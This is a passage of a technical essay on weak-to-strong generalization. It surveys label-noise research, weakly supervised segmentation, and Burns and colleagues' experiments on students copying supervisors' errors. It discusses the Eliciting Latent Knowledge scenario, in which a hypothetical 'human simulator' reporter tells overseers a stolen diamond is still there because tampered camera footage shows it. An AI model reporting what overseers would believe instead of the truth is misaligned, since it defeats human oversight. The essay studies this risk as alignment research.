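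| LPCAM | 71.2% | 68.6% | 46.8% | 44.5% |
| SAM with the correct tags | 86.4% | 72.7% | 64.4% | 50.8% |
| People | 100% | 75.3% | 100% | 53.5% |

On COCO, SAM's masks fell 35.6 points short of the ground truth, but a segmenter trained on them scored only 2.7 points lower than one trained on the ground truth. The result was similar for LPCAM on VOC, where the masks fell 28.8 points short and the segmenter lost 6.7 points.

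The segmenter may have corrected many of the errors, or the errors may have been in places where it would have failed anyway, such as thin or crowded objects. We can't tell which from the table, because it gives the masks' scores on training images, whose tags were available, and the segmenter's scores on new images without tags. For the same reason, we can't use it to calculate a PGR. A direct test would compare the two on the same images and count how many of the masks' mistakes the segmenter repeats.

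Li and Boykov argue that segmenters tend to reproduce errors when the pseudo-masks label them as certain, and they tested a way to avoid this. Suppose the map gives a pixel on the rails a 60% chance of being train and 40% of being background. Most methods round this to "train". Under the standard training penalty, a segmenter that assigns 100% probability to the right answer, "background", then receives an infinite penalty.

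Li and Boykov keep the percentages and use a different penalty:

penalty = −ln Σ_c y_c σ_c

Here y_c is the map's probability for class c and σ_c is the segmenter's. For the pixel on the rails, the penalty is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, for a confident "background" and −ln 0.6, or 0.51, for a confident "train". Agreeing with the map still gives the lower penalty, but the difference is small enough that other evidence can outweigh it. A second penalty supplies that evidence by discouraging changes of class except at the edges of SAM's masks.

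The results on VOC differed widely, although the maps and SAM's edges were the same throughout. Rounded labels with the standard penalty gave 40.2%. Keeping the percentages raised this only to 43.3%, but also changing the penalty raised it to 74.6%. Rescaling the maps brought the score to 77.8%. When Li and Boykov replaced SAM's edges with ones based on colour, widened in the same way, the score fell to 64.7%. They didn't retune the other settings for each comparison, so the differences may be somewhat exaggerated.

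In this experiment, the segmenter could overcome many of the map's errors, but it needed information about where the map was uncertain, and it did much better with outlines from SAM. It's encouraging that a supervisor of a superhuman model might also be able to report doubts, but those reports wouldn't help with mistakes that the supervisor makes confidently.

Das and colleagues trained a segmenter on the rough outlines in Cityscapes, where human annotators had often mislabelled walls, fences and terrain. On terrain, it had an IoU of 44.5%, compared with 64.2% for a segmenter trained on full masks. That drop of 19.7 points is much larger than the average drop of 6.1, and the segmenter seems to have copied the annotators' mistakes. But IoU dropped by only 5.7 points on walls and 7.8 on fences, so mislabelling doesn't always do this much harm.

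### Why rails are harder than heads

Partial activation may be easier to correct than false activation because it varies more between photographs. If an elephant's head is behind a tree, the classifier must rely on the body, so the map for that photograph will cover the body. Over many photographs, the segmenter is trained on bodies labelled "elephant" at least some of the time, and the similar colour of neighbouring pixels helps fill in the rest. Tag-only methods have made a lot of progress this way.

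Rails may appear in a set of photographs only when a train does. Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a train on rails and the other 900 show neither. A classifier that detects only rails will get every tag right, so training on the tags won't push it to detect the train instead. If we add 20 photographs of empty track without the tag "train", the rail detector gets all 20 wrong and has to change to fit the tags.

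Chen and Sun describe a remedy that does almost exactly this. Researchers searched another collection for photographs that the classifier rated as likely to contain a train, removed by hand those that did, and trained the classifier on the rest as examples without trains. Together with similar pictures for other classes, this raised one method's VOC score from 68.1% to 69.8%. *Foundation Model Assisted Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Yang and Gong, 2023) describes a different remedy that uses CLIP. An earlier method added a list of background classes, including "railroad", so that CLIP could match the rails to that word instead of "train". In both cases, a person who knew that rails aren't part of a train supplied the missing information.

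SAM is less helpful here, since it can find the edge of the rails but can't identify them. Chen and colleagues' method keeps any SAM mask that the pseudo-mask covers by more than half. If the pseudo-mask for "train" covers 60% of the rails, the method will label all of the rails "train". They found that SAM could make the labels worse when the activation map had picked out the wrong object, and Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Literature Review on Emerging Trends in Pseudo-Label Refinement*, warn that this kind of refinement may amplify errors. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues say that earlier methods of adding SAM to activation maps reduced partial activation but didn't fix false activation. Their own method first uses an object detector to draw a box around the train.

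Image tags do little to distinguish roads from cars in the street scenes of Cityscapes, because nearly every image contains both. When Das and colleagues trained a leading tag-based method that already used SAM on Cityscapes, it never found the road, labelling it "bus" instead, and scored 5.8% overall. SeSAM scored 61.7% with the same segmentation network and one correctly labelled point per class in each image.

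## Random errors: why networks tolerate uniform label noise

Segmenters had more trouble with rails than with elephants' heads because the mistake about rails was much the same in every photograph. At the opposite extreme is uniform label noise, where every wrong label is equally likely whatever the image shows. Networks can learn well even when a great many labels are wrong in this way.

Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, randomly swapped up to 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. They compared a network that started from random weights with one pretrained on ImageNet and one pretrained on the CIFAR-10 photographs without labels. They then trained each network briefly on the noisy labels and scored it against correct ones.

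| Wrong labels | No pretraining | Pretrained on ImageNet | Pretrained on unlabelled CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3% | 89.4% | 88.6% |
| 20% | 80.4% | 87.3% | 86.5% |
| 40% | 73.0% | 81.9% | 82.8% |
| 60% | 59.5% | 74.0% | 77.5% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 33.7% | 57.2% |

Every network was more accurate than its noisy labels. When 60% of the labels were wrong, the network in the last column scored 77.5%. If we treat the labels as a supervisor with 40% accuracy, the PGR is (77.5 − 40) / (88.6 − 40), or 0.77.

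### Why the true answer stays the commonest label

Suppose there are C classes and a share e of the labels is wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other C − 1 classes. An image gets its true label with probability 1 − e and each wrong label with probability e/(C − 1). The true label is therefore the commonest as long as

1 − e > e / (C − 1)

Multiplying both sides by C − 1 and collecting the terms in e gives

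e < (C − 1) / C

With ten classes, the limit is 90% wrong labels. If half the labels are wrong, the true class still gets 50% of them and each of the other nine gets about 5.6%. A student that learns the most common label for each kind of image will give the right answer, even without identifying which labels were wrong. This is why the half-wrong labels in Hinton's digit example did so little damage. The limit is 50% with two classes and 99.9% with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

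Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, give a version that also covers ambiguous images. Let p_k be the probability that an image like this one really belongs to class k. Uniform noise turns it into

q_k = (1 − Ce/(C − 1)) p_k + e/(C − 1)

The formula multiplies every class's probability by the same number and then adds the same amount, so the classes keep their order as long as the multiplier is positive. The multiplier reaches zero when e = (C − 1)/C, the same limit as before.

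A blurry picture might have a 70% chance of being a cat and a 30% chance of being a dog. With ten classes and half the labels wrong, "cat" falls to 36.7%, "dog" falls to 18.9%, and each of the other classes rises from zero to 5.6%. "Cat" is still the best answer, but its lead has shrunk from 40 points to about 18. A smaller lead takes more examples to detect, so even noise below the limit increases the amount of training data a student needs.

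### When errors favour one wrong answer

In pair-swapping, all the errors in a class go to one other class, so every mislabelled cat might be labelled a dog. If a fraction e of a class's labels are wrong, the true label has a share of 1 − e and the wrong one has e, so the true label is the most common only when e is below 50%, however many classes there are. If the errors are spread evenly over s wrong classes, this limit is s/(s + 1).

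Oyen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10. The table shows the accuracy they got with CleanLab, which removes training examples whose labels look wrong.

| Wrong classes that share the errors | Limit | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | 80% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 83.4% | 21.7% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 86.3% | 73.1% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.7% | 50.7% |

Accuracy collapses once the noise passes the limit in each row. The 4.5% in the top row is below the 10% expected from random guessing because the network has learned to answer with the wrong class of each pair.

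Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, ran a similar experiment with handwritten digits. They added 20 noisy labels for every correct one and gradually skewed the noise towards particular wrong digits. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the correct one. Errors can therefore follow some pattern without doing harm, as long as the correct label remains the most common.

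### When errors depend on the image

Unlike the errors discussed so far, the husky judge's errors depend on the image as well as its class. The judge is right about 80% of the thousand photographs, which is well within the limit for four classes, but labels every husky in snow "wolf". Even if the same judge labeled a million more photographs, "wolf" would still be the only label for huskies in snow.

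Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure this problem one image at a time. With p for the true probabilities and q for the noisy ones, their "relative signal strength" is

M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes j, of (max q − q_j) / (max p − p_j)

The numerator is how far the most common noisy label leads class j, and the denominator is how far the true answer leads class j. Suppose an image is certainly a cat and its noisy labels are 60% "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "frog". The smallest ratio is for "dog", (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0), so the signal strength is 0.3. If "dog" were the most common label, the signal strength would be zero.

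Now suppose the signal strength is above some value κ for most images, but not for a share r of them. Zhu and colleagues proved that no method of learning from n noisy labels can guarantee an average error, beyond that of the best possible classifier, lower than roughly

r (C − 1)/C + constant / (κ√n)

More labels shrink only the second term. The huskies in snow are 20% of the thousand photographs and there are four classes, so the first term is 0.2 × 3/4, or 15%. A student that could identify the photographs with useless labels could reach an error of 15% by guessing at random on those and getting a quarter of them right. If the student learns the judge's labels instead, it gets all of those photographs wrong, and its error is 20%.

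The theorem covers the worst case and assumes the student learns only from the noisy labels. It doesn't rule out (b), since a pretrained student may already have learned something about huskies that the labels don't show. But it does mean the reassuring limit of (C − 1)/C no longer applies.

Mislabelling only 10% of the examples can significantly reduce accuracy when the errors fall mainly on the clearest examples of each class. Oyen and colleagues found this using artificial points in ten classes. The wrong labels created false boundaries in places where the right answer should be obvious.

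### Memorising the wrong labels

Uniform noise would not mislead a student that learned only the most common label for each kind of image, but standard training pushes a network to reproduce every label in the training set. The 2016 paper *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* reports that ordinary networks fitted the CIFAR-10 training labels perfectly even after researchers replaced all of them with random ones. The random labels had no relation to the images, so the networks had to memorise them. A network that can do this can also memorise the wrong labels in a partly mislabelled dataset.

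Networks tend to learn useful patterns before they memorize wrong labels, according to earlier research reviewed in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026). Training adjusts a network's weights after each small batch of examples. The likely reason, according to Rolnick and colleagues, is that the correct labels in a batch push the weights in a consistent direction, while random labels push them in many different directions and roughly cancel out. Wrong labels take longer to learn because the network has to fit them one by one.

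This suggests stopping training early, before the network has memorised much. Another option is regularisation, which changes training to discourage memorising. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tests a regulariser on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. The network became worse at reproducing the wrong labels but still fitted the correct ones well and became more accurate on new images.

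Pretraining can help too. Szczecina and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with 60% of the labels wrong, for ten times as long as in their main experiment. The network without pretraining reached its best accuracy and then quickly got worse as it memorised the errors. The pretrained network reached a higher accuracy and declined more slowly.

Large, deep networks can memorise random labels without getting worse at the task. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks on 5,600 correctly labelled images of cats and dogs, plus 1,400 images of cars labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars. Larger, deeper networks did best after they had memorised every car, so stopping early brought no visible benefit. The result was similar when the randomly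 labelled images were cats and dogs rather than cars.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová studied how this is possible in a simpler model, a kernel method, which predicts by comparing each new example with the training examples. One part of the comparison captures the rule the examples share, and another mostly changes the model's answers on the training examples themselves. With the right balance between the two, the model can fit every wrong label and still learn the rule, and it is most accurate on new examples when it has fitted them all. How large networks might reach a similar balance is still an open question.

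### How many labels, and how good the features

In most noise experiments, adding wrong labels also means having fewer correct ones. Rolnick and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the correct labels and adding randomly labelled examples. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still classified 91% of new digits correctly. Some random labels are correct by chance, so the true label made up about 10.9% of each digit's labels, compared with 9.9% for each wrong one. In total, 89.1% of the labels were wrong, just below the formula's limit of 90%.

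Detecting such a small lead takes a lot of data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random ones for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50, so the total number of training examples rose from about 22,000 to 510,000. Rolnick and colleagues also found that clean labels always worked better than the same number of noisy ones.

The limit also does little to predict how much accuracy a network will lose before reaching it. For example, Szczecina and colleagues classified satellite images by land use with a linear probe trained on features from Meta's DINOv2, an earlier version of the pretrained network in Li and Boykov's segmentation work. With 40% uniform noise, accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 92.6%.

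Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, ran a similar experiment on photographs of skin lesions. They reported balanced accuracy, which averages the scores for the eight diagnoses so that rare ones count as much as common ones. With 40% uniform noise, the linear probe's balanced accuracy fell from 62.2% to 40.9%, even though the noise was well below the 87.5% limit for eight classes.

The skin task was harder to begin with, and the number of images per diagnosis varied widely, from 239 for the rarest to 12,875 for the most common. At a noise level of 40%, about 143 images of the rarest diagnosis keep their correct label, while about 1,430 images of other conditions are mislabeled with it. This wouldn't matter if the features separated the diagnoses perfectly, because most images of the rare condition would still have the right label. But when the features overlap, the wrong labels can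 easily outweigh the few correct ones.

Noisy labels are usually worth having. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares CLIP without further training to CLIP adapted with noisy labels. Methods designed to cope with noise gave better results than using no labels.

### Whether human errors are harder

Human errors did prove harder than synthetic ones in the most careful comparison, though the gap varied widely between datasets. Wei and colleagues counted how often their crowd workers mistook each CIFAR class for each of the others. They then generated synthetic errors with the same frequencies but assigned them to images at random within each class. The two sets differed only in which images were mislabeled, such as which trucks were labeled as cars. The researchers trained the same network on each set in the standard way.

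| Human labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Gain with synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 4.4 points |
| CIFAR-10, first worker | 17% | 85.0% | 6.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three labels | 40% | 77.7% | 9.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40% | 55.5% | 1.2 points |

The "worst" set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three workers gave one, so by design it collects mistakes about confusing images. Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised human errors more readily than synthetic ones, and suggested this is because people make more mistakes on misleading images.

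The training method also made a big difference. DivideMix, which sets aside labels that look wrong and treats those images as unlabelled, reduced the gap on CIFAR-10 to less than half a point. ELR did slightly better with the human errors than with the synthetic ones.

Szczecina and colleagues used the same human labels, and their results allow a rough comparison with uniform noise. With about 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the network without pretraining scored 72.7% on human errors and 73.0% on uniform ones. Pretraining on the unlabelled images added 6.0 points with human errors and 9.8 with uniform ones. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 3.7 and 9.0 points. The pretraining lasted twice as long in the uniform experiments, but its benefits had begun to level off by the shorter length, so I doubt that the extra pretraining explains the whole difference.

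In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), label errors from web searches did less harm than uniform errors in three of four comparisons, each averaged over ten noise levels. The team collected about 800,000 human judgments on whether images from Google's image search matched their labels, then replaced up to 80% of the images in two datasets with wrongly labelled ones from the web. A network learning to recognise car models without pretraining averaged 77.7% accuracy with web errors and 53.8% with uniform ones. The exception was a pretrained network classifying more general photographs, which averaged 81.6% with web errors and 82.3% with uniform ones.

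Jiang and colleagues suspect that web errors do less harm because the wrong images still resemble the right ones. Another likely reason is that many of the wrong images show something outside all the classes, which will never appear in the test. When Rolnick and colleagues added wrongly labelled images from a different dataset, accuracy fell about half as much as with wrongly labelled images from the same dataset. But web errors were harder to counteract. At a noise level of 50%, a method that Jiang and colleagues designed for noisy labels improved accuracy by 16.3% with uniform errors and 2.4% with web errors.

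### The likelihood test, and a reply

Below the limit, the true class is still the most common label under uniform noise, whether or not (b) is true. These results therefore belong with the digit experiment, close to Experiment A, and someone who gave (b) a 30% chance before seeing them should still give it about 30%. This holds even for the network that learned from 100 random labels for every correct one.

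A defender of the vision evidence could reply that some real human error is close to random. People click the wrong button or lose concentration, and supervisors of a superhuman model will too. If the student model doesn't learn to copy these slips, it will be better than its supervisors in a way that matters in practice.

Data from Wei and colleagues support part of this reply. Wei and colleagues describe the workers' errors as roughly a mixture of two patterns. Workers often confused a few similar classes, mislabelling about 25% to 30% of trucks and cars as each other, and made errors at a low, fairly uniform rate among the remaining classes. Having three workers vote also removed many of the mistakes.

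The rest of the error is clearly not random. A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that errors on CIFAR-10 did not depend on the particular image (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶). *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) likewise argues for treating labelling errors as a structured result of human judgment, with separate contributions from the item, the annotator and the circumstances.

More importantly for (b), the random share of errors seems to shrink when people lack the knowledge that a task requires. In a trial run on CIFAR-100, Wei and colleagues found that workers struggled with classes that require some knowledge of biology, such as different kinds of tree. Combining three workers' labels reduced the errors less than it did on CIFAR-10. The supervisors of a superhuman model would lack even more of the knowledge they need.

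Tolerance of random errors alone could give a student a high PGR on the bird photographs. If half of the small model's 400 errors were random slips and half were confusions between warblers, a student that corrected all the slips but none of the warbler errors would score 80%. With a ceiling of 90%, its PGR would be 0.67, although it would still get all 200 of those warblers wrong.

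## Systematic errors: what students learn when mistakes have a pattern

Writers on alignment expect many of the mistakes that human supervisors make to follow a pattern, as the warbler errors do. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that learns to predict people's ratings perfectly will therefore also predict their mistakes, including which wrong answers they would rate highly.

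### Learning the truth or learning the supervisor

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that it kept showing the diamond after a thief had taken it. To predict that picture, the system has to represent the tampering somehow, but a person watching the video sees only a diamond.

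The developers add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on answers from people who have watched the videos. Two very different reporters could do well in this training:

- A direct translator takes what the system has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms. After the theft, it answers "no".
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. After the theft, it answers "yes".

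In the notation used earlier for the husky judge, the translator learns y and the simulator learns h(φ(x)). If every human answer in the training set is correct, the two reporters give the same answers there and fit the labels equally well. If a person makes even one mistake, the simulator fits the labels better, because it makes the same mistake.

An idealised calculation shows how fast this advantage could grow. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and the supervisor is right 80% of the time. A student that aims at the truth has to treat the other 20% of the labels as noise, so it gives a correct label a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.2. A perfect simulator gives every label a probability of 1. The average label then favours the simulator by

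0.8 log₂(1/0.8) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) = 0.72 bits

If the student starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth, or about 10 bits, 14 labels are enough to cancel them. But because people are complicated, a simulator of a person might take a million more bits to specify than the truth, and cancelling that advantage would take about 1.4 million labels.

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains weak-to-strong generalization in a similar way. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth, but pretraining gives the student an initial bias towards the truth. Real networks don't learn this neatly, so the numbers are only illustrative. Still, the outcome seems to depend on how hard the supervisor is to imitate and how many labels the student gets.

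### Equal accuracy, unequal results

Burns and colleagues tested this directly in three experiments. In the first, they used SciQ, a collection of science questions, and trained linear probes on the internal features of a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family. Each supervisor was a probe that could use only the first k features, while the student probe could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by ignoring the extra features. The supervisors learned from 10,000 correctly labelled examples and then labelled another 13,000 for the student.

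These supervisors fit the definition of a less competent judge almost perfectly, with the first k features as φ(x). Their students barely improved on them. The students agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right 70% of the time and a student agrees with it 90% of the time, the student must have copied at least 20 of the supervisor's 30 mistakes per 100 examples.

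The researchers then made new labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct answers at random. This time the students were much more accurate than their labels. Finally, the researchers added random flips to the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. A student trained on this mixture was about as accurate as the 300-feature supervisor. It had filtered out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own.

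The second experiment covered more kinds of mistake. For each of several language tasks, Burns and colleagues made six sets of labels with the same number of errors:

- labels from a real weak model
- correct labels with random flips
- correct labels with flips on the longest questions
- correct labels with flips on the shortest questions
- correct labels with flips where the strong ceiling model was least confident
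- correct labels with flips where the ceiling model was right and most confident

The PGR varied widely between the six. The students' progress during training helps explain why. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout, because they never learned the errors. With labels from a real weak model, they often improved at first and then got worse as they picked up its mistakes. When the errors were on the longest questions, students got worse much sooner. They could learn this pattern because length is easy to detect, even though getting long questions wrong is not a natural mistake.

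In the third experiment, the researchers made the weak model trivial to imitate. They added its verdict to every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct", and asked the student for its own verdict. The table shows the average PGR with and without the confidence term, which rewards a student for being sure of its own answers.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Weak model's verdict in the prompt |
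|---|---|---|
| Standard | About 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence term | About 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence term still helped on a few tasks, but the gains otherwise disappeared. This is an extreme case, because reading the supervisor's answer from a prompt is far easier than predicting a person's answer. Still, it counts against the hope that a pretrained model will rely on what it learned in pretraining however easy the supervisor is to copy. These students copied the supervisor even though their pretraining and labels were the same as before.

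All three experiments used language tasks, but they also matter for the vision benchmarks. The random flips in the first two are uniform label noise with two classes. The first experiment also used a linear probe as the student, as the satellite and skin-lesion studies did, and it did not depend on the features coming from text. So a vision benchmark that reports only the share of wrong labels leaves out whether the errors follow a pattern, which can decide the result. Burns and colleagues say that it is trivial to choose errors from which students generalize well, such as random noise, and that such errors are very unlike those that matter for superhuman models.

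### When copying a mistake costs too much

A student doesn't always copy its teacher's mistakes, even when they have a pattern. Lang and colleagues argue that the student will do better than its teacher when it can't fit those mistakes without making additional errors.

Suppose a judge labels ten photographs of huskies, calling the eight on grass "husky" and the two in snow "wolf". A student represents animals by their heads and tails and ignores the background. To this student, each husky in snow looks the same as three huskies on grass, with no overlap between the two groups, so it must give all four in a group the same label. If it calls the two in snow "wolf", it must also call six on grass "wolf", and it disagrees with the judge six times. If it calls all ten "husky", it disagrees only twice. Training favours the option with fewer disagreements, so the student learns to label the two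 in snow correctly.

Another student's features include snow. It can call just those two photographs "wolf" and never disagree with the judge, so it copies both mistakes.

The first student does well only because the judge is usually right about huskies. But among the thousand photographs described earlier, the judge got all 200 huskies in snow wrong and only the 50 on grass right. A student that ignores snow would disagree with the judge least by calling every husky a wolf, so it would get all 250 wrong.

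Lang and colleagues turn this idea into a bound. Let α be the teacher's error rate on one class, and d the share of that class on which the student disagrees with the teacher. Two examples are neighbours if they are close variations of each other, such as two paraphrases of one sentence. A number c measures how well the correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones. Roughly, any large group containing a share s of the correctly labelled examples must have neighbours among at least a share cs of the wrongly labelled ones. If the student always gives neighbours the same label, then under some further conditions

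student's error ≤ d + α(1 − 3c/2)

If a teacher is wrong on 20% of the examples and a student disagrees with it on 20% of them, the student's error is at most 10% when c is 1, half the teacher's. When c is 0.5, the bound is 25%, which doesn't guarantee any improvement.

They tested the theory on film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared in it more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. A student that only counts words could copy this rule perfectly by counting the same two words. The actual students used features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that represents the meaning of a text, and couldn't fit the rule exactly. The table gives the worst result from five training runs, and the bound comes from a tighter version of the formula.

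| True class of the review | Estimated c | Rule's error | Bound on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The students corrected most of the rule's mistakes about negative reviews but made no net correction to its mistakes about positive ones. The theory distinguished these two cases, although the estimates of c came from a heuristic search and there is only one small dataset. It is also encouraging for claim (b) that students corrected any of these mistakes, since extra time would not have helped a rule that uses only two words.

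### Learning from a teacher misled by backgrounds

The husky judge relies on a spurious correlation, because snow often goes with wolves but doesn't make an animal a wolf. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied image models whose teachers had learned from data with such correlations.

One of the datasets, Waterbirds, combines pictures of birds with pictures of backgrounds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. These last two groups, the minority, make up about 5% of the total. A teacher that relies on the background will label the other 95% correctly.

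The other datasets have similar patterns. Nearly all the faces in BFFHQ are of young women or old men. In the biased version of ImageNet-9, every object has a background typical of its class. In the fourth dataset, BG-COCO, which Liu and colleagues made, most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors.

The experiments used five pretrained image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, which gave ten pairs of a weaker teacher and a stronger student. The teachers and students were linear probes on these models' features. Every test set had equal numbers of images from each group, so a model that relied on backgrounds would score badly.

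When teacher and student both worked with biased images, the students did better than their teachers on average on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues then gave the students more balanced images, still labelled by the biased teachers. The students' advantage in average accuracy shrank in seven to nine of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset, even though more balanced images normally help a model stop relying on the background. With teachers trained on balanced data, the advantage grew in most pairs as the students' images became more balanced. In general, students gained most when their images had about the same mix of groups as the teacher's training data.

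The theory that Liu and colleagues developed explains why. It is simplest when the student has plenty of images and represents the groups in a completely different way from the teacher. Let l be the minority's share of the teacher's training data, u its share of the student's images, and t its share of the test. Let r measure how different the two groups look to the teacher, and let p, which is at least 2, measure how complicated the teacher's picture of the groups is. Apart from a factor common to both,

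teacher's error = p + r(t − l)²

student's error = 1 + r(u − l)²

The table uses invented values of 3 for p and 10 for r, with a balanced test (t = 0.5).

| Minority share of teacher's data | Minority share of student's images | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.03 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 50% | 5.03 | 3.03 |
| 50% | 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 5% | 3.00 | 3.03 |

The teacher's labels are most reliable on the mix of backgrounds it was trained on. A student that can't detect the background features the teacher uses averages the teacher's labels across backgrounds, so many of the teacher's errors cancel out. If the student's images have a different mix of backgrounds, that average is biased. In the last row, this bias makes the student slightly worse than its teacher, and more images wouldn't fix it.

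The full theory also covers students that represent the groups in much the same way as their teachers. These students gain less because they can pick up more of the teacher's reliance on backgrounds, and simulations by Liu and colleagues showed the same thing. Much as with the two husky students, a student that detects the same irrelevant features as its supervisor can more easily copy the supervisor's mistakes.

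These experiments are better evidence for (b) than the ones with uniform noise, because a teacher's mistakes about waterbirds on land do have a pattern. However, the teacher in the theory makes mistakes only because it has too little labelled data. With enough data, even biased data, it would learn the correct rule, so the theory describes a supervisor who would improve if someone bought more labelled data. The teachers in the image experiments may also have lacked useful features, but the results don't show how much of their error came from that and how much from too little data. Someone who rejects (b) could reasonably have expected these students to beat their teachers.

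### Retraining on the confident cases

Liu and colleagues also found a way to improve the students. After the usual training, they picked out the images about which the student was most confident and trained it again on those, with a different penalty for disagreeing with the teacher. If s is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label, the new penalty is

(1 − s^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the student gives the teacher's label a probability of only 1%. The standard penalty, −ln s, is 4.6. With q at 0.7, the new penalty is 1.37 and can never exceed 1.43. This makes it cheaper for the student to disagree firmly with a wrong label, much like the penalty that Li and Boykov used for segmentation.

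The method improved average accuracy in 67 of the 70 combinations of models and data that Liu and colleagues tested. The mean improvement relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, with a biased teacher and balanced images, accuracy on the worst group rose by 32%. The method also did better on Waterbirds than the confidence term from Burns and colleagues.

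With biased teachers and balanced images, much of the improvement came from leaving images out. The images students were most confident about came almost entirely from the majority groups, and nearly all had correct labels. Retraining on them therefore avoided most of the teacher's mistakes, and what students learned from these easy images carried over to the hard ones. This depends on students being unsure about the images the teacher gets wrong. A student that has seen 200 huskies in snow, all labelled "wolf", could be very confident that every one of them is a wolf.

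The researchers also had information that the supervisors in (b) would lack. They knew which teachers were biased, and for biased teachers with balanced images, they searched only among the smaller subsets. They could set aside correctly labelled, balanced images for validation.

### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues found that larger students consistently agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. This happened even though training rewarded all students for matching the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, and the larger students had more capacity to do so.

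This is the best evidence against the worry about human simulators. A small model's mistakes may be so peculiar to it that a larger model can't easily learn them from a limited number of examples. The forum essay *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* compares the student to someone reading a textbook full of typos. Readers who consider only grammatical sentences can't learn the typos, so they learn roughly the correct text.

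When EleutherAI used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion, the student again outperformed its supervisor, this time on all 21 datasets where there was room for improvement. Training with the confidence term did better than standard training on 16 of them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even so, the large students in the main experiments copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. On reward modelling, when the gap between student and supervisor was wide, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but identifying the peak requires the correct answers. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should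 end up imitating the supervisor perfectly, with a PGR of zero.

### Are people easier to copy than small models?

Burns and colleagues also explain why their encouraging result might not last. Their students had little reason to know how a small language model behaves, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they learn from human writing as current ones do. Imitating a human supervisor could be easy for such a model.

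The forum essay makes a similar point about pretraining data. If GPT-4's pretraining had included a lot of text from the small model that later supervised it, GPT-4 could easily have learned to mimic that model. When people are the supervisors, pretraining normally does include a lot of their text, because human writing makes up much of the data. In the earlier calculation, a simulator needed a million extra bits because it had to specify a whole person. A model that can already predict people well would need far fewer, so fewer labels would be enough for training to favor the simulator.

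According to the essay, a strong enough student with enough labels should eventually mimic its supervisor. The essay compares this to old video game consoles, which a computer can imitate faithfully only if it is much more powerful than they are. If the same is true of students, copying might decrease as they grow and then increase again, and the trend that Burns and colleagues found would be only the first half of the curve. The essay gives no experimental evidence for the second half.

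As a remedy, the essay proposes limiting the total influence of the weak labels by making each new one count for less. The student would then never collect enough evidence to become a perfect mimic. The essay concedes that this gives no additional reason to expect superhuman performance.

A model that can predict people's answers won't necessarily give those answers, since the labels might still draw out what it knows about the task itself. But its knowledge of people and its knowledge of the task could both fit the labels well, and the supervisor can't easily tell which one the model is using. EleutherAI concludes that even when a model generalizes in the right direction, checking this requires something more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

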